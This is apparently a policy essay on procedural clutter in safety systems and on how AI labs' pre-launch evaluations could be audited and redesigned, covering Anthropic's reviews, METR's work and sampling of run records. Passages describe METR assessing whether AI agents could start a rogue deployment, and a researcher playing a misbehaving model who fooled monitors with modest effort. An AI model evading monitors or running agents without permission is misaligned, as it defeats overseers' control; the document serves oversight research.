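Clutter accumulates because adding a rule is easier than removing one. After an accident, managers face pressure to add a requirement, but people seldom have to justify keeping an old one. A manager who deletes a rule may also be blamed for the next accident. A safety coordinator quoted in AIHS's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026) described a generic policy that "does not match what we actually do now".

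Useless rules waste time, and people who have to follow them may take other rules less seriously too. The evidence that they cause accidents is still weak. Raheemy and colleagues, who held focus groups with construction safety specialists and visited 11 building sites, acknowledge that nobody has firmly established a causal link between clutter and serious injuries. They also warn that a company can remove too much. Much of what they call clutter is useful activity that is badly designed or applied, and it should be fixed instead.

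The clearest evidence on removing procedures comes from a randomised experiment outside safety. In *Is This Really Kneaded?*, Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2025) surveyed workers and managers at a large German bakery chain about every checklist used in its shops. The company then dropped two checklists that staff considered especially slow and useless from a randomly chosen half of its shops. Sales rose in those shops, far fewer managers left, and measurable workplace problems did not increase. The random selection makes this much stronger evidence of cause and effect than any of the hospital studies. But mistakes at a bakery do little harm, and a check against a rare disaster could seem just as useless to the people who fill it in.

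Hawaii Pacific Health, a group of hospitals and clinics, asked all its employees in 2017 to nominate record-keeping tasks that were badly designed or pointless. In *Getting Rid of Stupid Stuff*, Ashton (2018) explains that several requirements had unintentionally applied to patients of the wrong ages. The organisation also reviewed the 12 computer alerts that doctors ignored most often and removed 10 of them, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Physician viewpoint how to remove stupid stuff from EHRs*. By late 2018 it had approved 87 staff requests, For The Record reports.

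These numbers show that staff can find rules to remove, but they don't measure whether patients were as safe afterwards. An alert that everyone ignores gives no protection, but it may still concern a real danger. In that case, showing it only when it matters is better than removing it.

A study of Logan Water, an Australian utility, is more favourable to removing safety documents. Water Source's *Unlocking increased productivity, cost savings and work satisfaction through safety decluttering* reports that researchers found that the documents had little to do with how crews kept themselves safe, and that removing clutter made the work more productive. The crews did highly repetitive work and had built safety into their habits. A crew facing an unfamiliar job would have fewer habits to rely on and might need the documents more.

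### Protecting a critical period

A sound procedure can fail because people are doing something else at the same time. In 1974 an Eastern Air Lines jet crashed while approaching Charlotte, North Carolina, killing more than 70 people. Investigators found that the pilots had been chatting about politics and used cars and lost track of their altitude. To prevent such distractions, the US Federal Aviation Administration introduced the sterile cockpit rule in 1981. It prohibits airline crews from doing anything not needed for the safe operation of the aircraft during taxiing, take-off and landing, and in most other flight below 10,000 feet.

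The rule applies to the airline as well as the pilots. An airline may not require a crew to order galley supplies or fill in payroll records during these periods, so a pilot who refuses is obeying the law. The altitude limit also makes it clear when the restriction begins and ends. Without it, each pilot would have to decide when the flight had become busy enough to stop talking, which is hard to do while distracted.

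The case for the rule rests largely on accidents like the one at Charlotte and on the plausible idea that distracted people make mistakes. Its effect is hard to measure because it applied to all US airlines at once, with no comparison group. Flying has become much safer since 1981, but aircraft, training and warning systems have also improved. The rule could also do harm if cabin crew took it to mean they should not disturb the pilots about smoke or a strange noise.

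Research on barcode checks supports the idea behind the sterile cockpit rule. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a review of interview and observation studies in hospitals, lists interruptions, including distractions from colleagues and patients, among the things that can undermine the checks. A ban on interruptions might still not work on a ward, because a nurse has to respond to a patient who is choking, while most of what the rule forbids can wait ten minutes.

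### How redesign differs from lowering the standard

An organisation can also eliminate a workaround by making it the official procedure. Suppose a hospital decides that nurses may scan a copy of the patient's barcode on the doorjamb. Overrides fall and every nurse complies, but the scan no longer establishes who is in the bed. Koppel and colleagues suspected that some hospitals had already accepted workarounds as best practice, which would have hidden those workarounds from the study. Four conditions help to distinguish a real redesign from one that only makes a workaround official. They are inferred from what went well and badly in the studies, none of which tested them separately.

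The organisation should state the purpose of each step before changing it. The purpose of scanning a wristband is to confirm that this patient should receive this medicine. A tougher wristband and a copy of the wristband on the door both make the nurse's job easier, but only the tougher wristband serves that purpose. Stating the purpose also exposes steps that have none, like the requirements in Hawaii that applied to the wrong age groups.

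The people who use a procedure should help rewrite it, as Hale and Borys also recommend. Nurses knew that the carts did not fit through some doors, and bakery staff knew which checklists wasted their time. But users also gain from having less to do, and they may not know what a step protects against. Some nurses in the barcode study did not realise that scanning added anything to their own checks. Someone who would not save time from the change should therefore check the new version against the procedure's stated purpose.

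New procedures should be tried on a small scale before general adoption. One expert quoted in *Study: Safety checklist reduces mortality* advised hospitals to use the surgical checklist in one operating room and test it again there before extending it to others. Researchers at Griffith University (2017) ran a pilot in seven supermarkets before their main trial of removing safety rules at the Woolworths chain in Australia. The bakery kept the old checklists in half its shops, which let it compare them with the new ones. Ontario's hospitals all adopted the surgical checklist within about two years, and afterwards nobody could tell whether the checklist or the way they had introduced it was to blame.

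The trial also has to measure both compliance and outcomes. Ontario published compliance of at least 98 per cent, but deaths and complications hardly changed. Researchers in Michigan knew that infections had fallen but not how often staff had followed each precaution, so they could not say which precautions to keep. An organisation that records compliance and outcomes can tell whether a procedure failed because people did not follow it or because it did not work.

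Outcomes are hard to measure when harm is rare, because a short trial without an accident is weak evidence of safety, as is a short run of uneventful launches. An organisation can instead plant known errors during a drill, such as a medicine labelled for another patient, and count the errors staff catch with the old procedure and with the new one.

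## How lab evaluations could be audited and redesigned

An AI lab could run the same kind of drill, for example by planting a faulty test setting and seeing whether its evaluators notice. Outsiders would still have to trust the lab's account of the result. By late 2026, several outside groups had reviewed AI companies' safety work using confidential material, mostly under voluntary agreements that the companies could leave. No leading lab appears to have published an outside check of whether it followed its own framework.

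### Anthropic's two kinds of outside review

Anthropic has promised a yearly compliance review and, in some circumstances, an adequacy review. The compliance review covers only the "main procedural commitments" in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, such as publishing Risk Reports on time and giving the board quarterly updates.

Anthropic had already made this promise when Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) wrote *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, so at least one review has probably fallen due. Anthropic does not seem to have published a result, and its log of policy updates lists none up to late May 2026. This does not establish a breach, because the policy does not require publication and a review may have taken place in private. The fullest public account of Anthropic's compliance is still the one the company wrote itself in October 2024.

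In the adequacy review, outside experts would read a nearly complete version of a Risk Report and publish their views on its reasoning, its conclusions and the redactions in the public version. Anthropic describes this as an experiment. It must commission a review only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public version is so heavily redacted that readers could not judge the conclusions. In August 2026 Anthropic concluded that no model had crossed that threshold, so it did not have to commission a review.

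The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request an external review. According to Mowshowitz, it had not done so for the August report, and he thought it should next time. In a July summary of its voluntary commitments, Anthropic (2026) described Risk Reports as "subject to review by independent external parties". A reader could easily conclude that these reviews happen regularly, but the policy does not guarantee that.

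Anthropic's policy requires reviewers to have experience of dangerous-capability tests and of how such tests can mislead. They may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or a close personal relationship with anyone there, and their income and reputation may not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. The Trust must approve the choice. Reviewers must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. These rules address part of the problem that the Gujarat experiment exposed, but Anthropic still proposes the reviewer, and the policy does not settle who pays.

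Outside reviewers would usually see a Risk Report too late to affect a decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report before it goes to the board and the Trust. Outside reviewers receive it within a week of that and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic wants to move towards finishing the outside review before the board and the Trust see the report.

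### What METR agreed to

METR's review of the automated-research section of Anthropic's February Risk Report was an adequacy review in practice. It accepted the section's conclusion but not the evidence for it. The review began on 6 March, about a month after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April and two finished versions on 27 April. A review that takes more than seven weeks would not fit into the last two weeks before a launch.

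A small METR team saw confidential material, including an internal critique of the report, and could question Anthropic's staff. In exchange, Anthropic could read METR's review before publication, remove sensitive details and veto its release. Anthropic removed nothing and did not use the veto, although the review was critical. For an earlier review, of the sabotage report, Anthropic had given METR the unredacted text.

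Anthropic's veto over publication was less dangerous than it sounds, because the terms let METR say throughout that it was reviewing the report. If Anthropic had blocked publication, people would have known that a review was missing. Still, a reviewer may soften a draft to avoid a veto, and no one outside could tell. METR wants future agreements to let companies remove sensitive details but not block publication.

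METR had already obtained better terms for a larger project. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited written reasoning, and shared confidential information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it very hard to shut down.

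METR assessed whole companies on a schedule unconnected to any launch, and hoped to do so again in late 2026. This approach removes the launch date as a reason to hurry, and also covers models that a company uses internally but has not released. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR calls it much more promising for assessing misalignment than testing one model at release. It is less suitable for assessing misuse by customers, since a company could release several models between assessments.

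The four companies could not block the public report, but they could remove or disguise their own confidential information. METR mentioned a removal only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. Any company could have withdrawn without explanation before approving the use of its information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and then left. METR disclosed these limits and acknowledged leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its assessment. It also said that its need for good relations with the companies had influenced its decisions.

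Working inside a company can reveal things that documents don't. A METR researcher spent several weeks at Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they had also covered the researcher's notes, which are roughly equivalent to a model's written reasoning.

At OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks on site examining how the company monitors its agents. OpenAI redacted large parts of their 61-page report, and the public can read only a summary, according to Le Fil IA's *Un audit de trois semaines sur site chez OpenAI* (2026). On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups, including Apollo and METR, to work inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of groups but noted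 that Sam Altman had promised in September to give such evaluators the same access as employees, which these agreements do not provide. OpenAI says the agreements fulfil a different commitment, made under a White House accord, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible.

### Choices in designing a compliance review

Homewood and colleagues set out what a company has to decide before it commissions a compliance review, and suggest three levels of ambition.

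| Decision | Minimal | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | A Big Four accounting firm | The same, with an AI evaluation firm | The same, with experts in several fields |
| What they see | Organisation charts, board minutes, public documents | Also internal procedures and interviews with staff | Also daily operations, test results and system logs |
| What they check against | The framework's own wording | A short list of specific controls | A detailed list of controls |
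| What becomes public | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| What follows from noncompliance | No delay | The company delays certain actions until it complies in a few key areas | The same, for more areas |
| When | Whenever the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The minimal version would be nearly useless for detecting departures from written procedures. Organisation charts and board minutes describe how a company intends to work, and Homewood and colleagues acknowledge that a reviewer who sees nothing else may miss how practice differs. To discover that a test was shortened, a reviewer needs at least to see the test plan and the logs and talk to the people who ran the test.

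No single type of firm is well suited to auditing lab evaluations. The Big Four accounting firms know how to check compliance and protect secrets but have little experience of advanced AI. Groups such as METR and Apollo understand advanced AI but have less experience of compliance checks and confidentiality. They are also small, and a group that sells evaluations to a lab has a reason not to upset it. One proposal is therefore for an accounting firm to lead the review and hire an evaluation firm to help, although sharing the work can blur who is responsible for mistakes.

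A control is a specific action that a reviewer can verify. A reviewer can easily establish whether a lab held a review meeting after each release, but it is hard to grade whether the lab followed an instruction like "Keep the safety case accurate after release." Because controls specify actions rather than goals, they can become too rigid. For example, a lab could hold every required meeting without discussing anything important.

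Even in the comprehensive version, a reviewer visits only once a year. If a lab launches a model every 45 days, that is one visit for every eight launches. Reviews could instead be tied to particular events, such as a launch. Homewood and colleagues point out that this would turn a weakness of inspections into an advantage, because any extra care people take while being watched would come when mistakes matter most. They also expect companies to resist, because a review tied to a launch could delay it.

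Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the nonprofit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 on the principle that AI companies should not grade their own homework (Fortune, 2026). The institute's proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), calls for audits that go well beyond compliance. Auditors would examine a whole company, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions. They would verify the company's claims and judge its practices against outside standards.

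Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. The first is the best of current practice, in which auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, auditors see more confidential information and take less on trust. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the leading labs. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible, but at the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change. For instance, a finding about one snapshot of a model would no longer apply once the company had trained the model further.

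### Auditing a sample of test runs

A reviewer who has the logs will seldom have time to read them all. Suppose the tests for one launch leave 200 run records, 10 of which depart from the protocol, and the reviewer picks 20 at random. If C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k records from n, the chance of finding at least one of the ten is

P = 1 − C(190, 20) / C(200, 20) ≈ 0.66

The reviewer would therefore find no departures about one time in three. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, they would need to read 51 records. If they read 20 and find no departures, they can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than 27 of the 200 runs departed from the protocol.

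A reviewer who knows where departures are likely can choose a sample that is more likely to include one. Suppose 40 of the runs took place in the last three days before the launch decision, and the reviewer draws ten records at random from those and ten from the other 160. If all ten departures are among the late runs, the sample has a 96 per cent chance of including at least one. If they are all among the earlier runs, the chance falls to about 49 per cent, so the decision to focus on late runs should rest on evidence.

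The calculation assumes that every run left a record. If staff can abandon a run without recording it, the records may omit the most important departures. A reviewer should first compare the number of records with an independent source, such as the bills for computing time.

If the reviewer finds one departure among the 20, the best estimate is ten in the whole set, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of one to 47. That range is too wide to justify dismissing the departure as an isolated slip or concluding that 5 per cent of the lab's runs break its rules.

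The reviewer should first ask whether the departure could have changed the launch decision. If the protocol required ten attempts at a hacking task and the model got five, the lab can repeat the test properly on the saved snapshot, which will settle the question sooner than arguing about who was at fault. The reviewer can then look for the cause, which may be a waiver, a failed tool, or someone stopping early to save time. The people who ran the test are more likely to explain if they know they won't be punished for their answers, as pilots do in cockpit audits.

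Once the reviewer knows what caused a departure, they should read every record that shares the cause, such as all runs by the same team or with the same tool, and then draw a new random sample from the remaining records. If the new sample contains no departures, the problem is probably confined to that cause. If it contains departures with unrelated causes, the reviewer has found a pattern and should examine whether staff can follow the procedure in the time allowed. Either way, the final report should include the original departure, even if the lab has already corrected it.

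### A redesigned procedure for one launch

An audit finds departures from the procedure after they happen. A lab could also change the procedure so that delays cause fewer of them. In the earlier example, the company finished training ten days late, on day 110, with its launch planned for day 120.

The first change would be a minimum test period, counted from the final snapshot. If the minimum is 15 days, the launch moves to day 125 without anyone having to ask for a delay. The period might include three days for a trial with experts, four for grading it, three for independent review, and five with nothing scheduled. The unscheduled days are the most important because they leave time for another experiment if a reviewer finds a gap. But a hurried manager will want to fill them, as Rasmussen would have predicted.

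The company would have to define "final" carefully, or it could start the clock with a half-finished model. The final snapshot should be the exact file that customers will use. Staff can confirm this with a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if the file changes. If the company trains the model further on day 118, the clock starts again. The company might allow a shorter repeat for certain small changes if it listed them beforehand.

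Staff would also fix their decision rules before the final snapshot arrives. They would write down which tests they will run, how many attempts the model gets, what score counts as worrying and when they may repeat a run, and give the document to someone outside the launch team. This would address the one-sided follow-up in Anthropic's staff survey and the habit of re-running only the tests with unwelcome results. The most helpful rule would cover unfinished or ambiguous tests. If the company had to treat the model as having crossed the threshold in those cases, nobody would gain by dropping a test. Staff could still correct a faulty test if they published the results from before and after the correction.

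Software rather than staff would record each run, including the model snapshot's fingerprint, the scaffold, the number of attempts, the network settings, the start and finish times, and whether anyone stopped the run early. Neither the evaluators nor the model should be able to edit the log. These records would reveal the abandoned runs and untested snapshots that a system card can leave out.

Logs would also help with settings that everyone assumes are correct, such as the open internet connections in the cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's August Risk Report disclosed a similar problem in a safeguard. For eleven months, the company's filters against bioweapons questions were off during 133 million exchanges with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A log alone would not have prevented this, so the software should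 also compare the logged setting with the required one and raise an alarm when they differ.

Some departures will still be reasonable. If illness reduces a panel of twelve experts to nine, the company might sensibly go ahead. The waiver would name one responsible executive, state what evidence is missing, and expire 30 days after the launch. By then the company must have run the missing part of the trial or restricted the model's use in that field. Because the company could otherwise renew the waiver at every launch, as NASA did, a second waiver of the same requirement should oblige it to fix the procedure or amend it publicly.

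A few steps could never be waived. The list might be:

- test the released version for each dangerous ability named in the framework;
- confirm that the test environment is sealed, by trying to get out of it;
- give an independent reviewer all the results, including abandoned runs;
- obtain a signature from someone who can stop the launch and is not responsible for its date.

This core list is meant to keep several safeguards from weakening at once. It has to be short, because people who cannot finish a long list may claim they did, as the surgical checklist figures from Ontario suggest. The company could change the list between launches but not during one. The company should also have an older, fully tested model ready to launch instead, as OpenAI did for GPT-4o.

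The last element is a review after release, perhaps at 30 and 90 days. Reviewers would sample the run records, check that waivers have been closed, and compare what staff predicted about the model with what users have managed to do with it. A scheduled review might have shown Anthropic sooner that a test in January had reached real systems. A lab should also promise in advance to publish the findings. After Anthropic's incidents, members of Congress had to ask, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, whether the company would release METR's findings in full and by what date.

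Nobody has tested this combination, and the evidence for its parts comes mostly from other industries. A lab could try it first on a minor model, plant a few faults such as a wrong network setting, and compare how many the evaluators catch under the new and old procedures.

### Objections

A lab could follow all of this and still release a dangerous model, because the procedures themselves may be inadequate. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who used to work on responsible AI at Meta, argues that outside testing alone will not make AI models safe and wants audits that can change how companies behave, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). This objection is a good reason to add adequacy reviews, but not to abandon compliance reviews. An expert who judges whether the tests were good enough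 has to assume that the company ran them as described. A compliance review can check that assumption, and a less specialised reviewer can carry it out.

Audits may make commitments worse, because a company that expects to be graded on them has a reason to make them vague. Homewood and colleagues suggest that reviewers point out commitments too unclear to assess. Reviewers could also count these separately. A framework with 40 commitments might then be rated "15 met, 2 broken and 23 impossible to check" instead of the much more flattering "38 of 40 met". This would expose vague commitments but would not stop a company from deleting precise ones. To prevent that, a law or an industry standard would have to set minimum requirements, such as the number of days for testing.

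The commercial objection is that a careful lab would lose ground to its rivals. Anthropic used a version of this argument when it dropped its commitment to pause, saying that if one developer stops while others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace. The argument is much stronger against an open-ended pause than against a fixed test period. A company that tests each model for an extra ten days releases each one ten days later, but the delays need not add up because it can train the next model during testing. Marketing staff can also plan around a test period they know about in advance.

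Ten days could still matter in a close race, and a lab acting alone may give up the rule the first time it loses a big customer. Published compliance reviews might reduce the pressure by showing each company that its rivals are following their own rules. Anthropic thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to oversee all the leading developers, which would spread the burden among them. Competitive pressure gives a lab a reason to support such oversight, but doesn't do much to justify cutting a two-week test in the meantime.

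There may also be too few people to do the work. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. The logs alone can be overwhelming. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident involved about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (word fragments) long, and 1.2 million file fragments from the agents' message board. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR spent about $400,000 on AI models to help read this material, and was still unsure whether the models' accounts were truthful.

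That was a major investigation, and a routine audit would need far less. If the records are automatic and the protocol is precise, a reviewer without AI expertise can compare 20 run records with the protocol. The few specialists could then concentrate on whether the tests are adequate. If reviewers use AI to read logs, they can measure its reliability by hiding known departures among the records and counting how many it finds. Brundage and colleagues also propose accrediting auditors and creating a body to oversee them, like the one that oversees accounting auditors in the United States. Both would take years to build, and rushing to license more auditors could lower the quality of the auditors.

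Labs have good reasons to limit what auditors see, because a stolen model could do great harm and every extra person with access is a risk. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020, though that figure covers all kinds of suppliers, not only reviewers. Banks and defence contractors manage the same risk by vetting auditors, making them read documents in a secure room and logging every file they open. Most of the procedure sketched above also needs little sensitive access, since a reviewer can check dates, fingerprints, the number of attempts and expired waivers without seeing how the company trained the model.

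Adequacy reviews need more access, and researchers are looking for ways to verify claims about a model without unrestricted access to it. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers on this problem. Until such methods are ready, the public will often have to rely on a reviewer who has seen material it cannot see. The reviewer should therefore state whether anything the company removed would have changed a reader's view of the conclusions. METR did this in its report on the four companies, and Anthropic's policy requires it of anyone who reviews a Risk Report.
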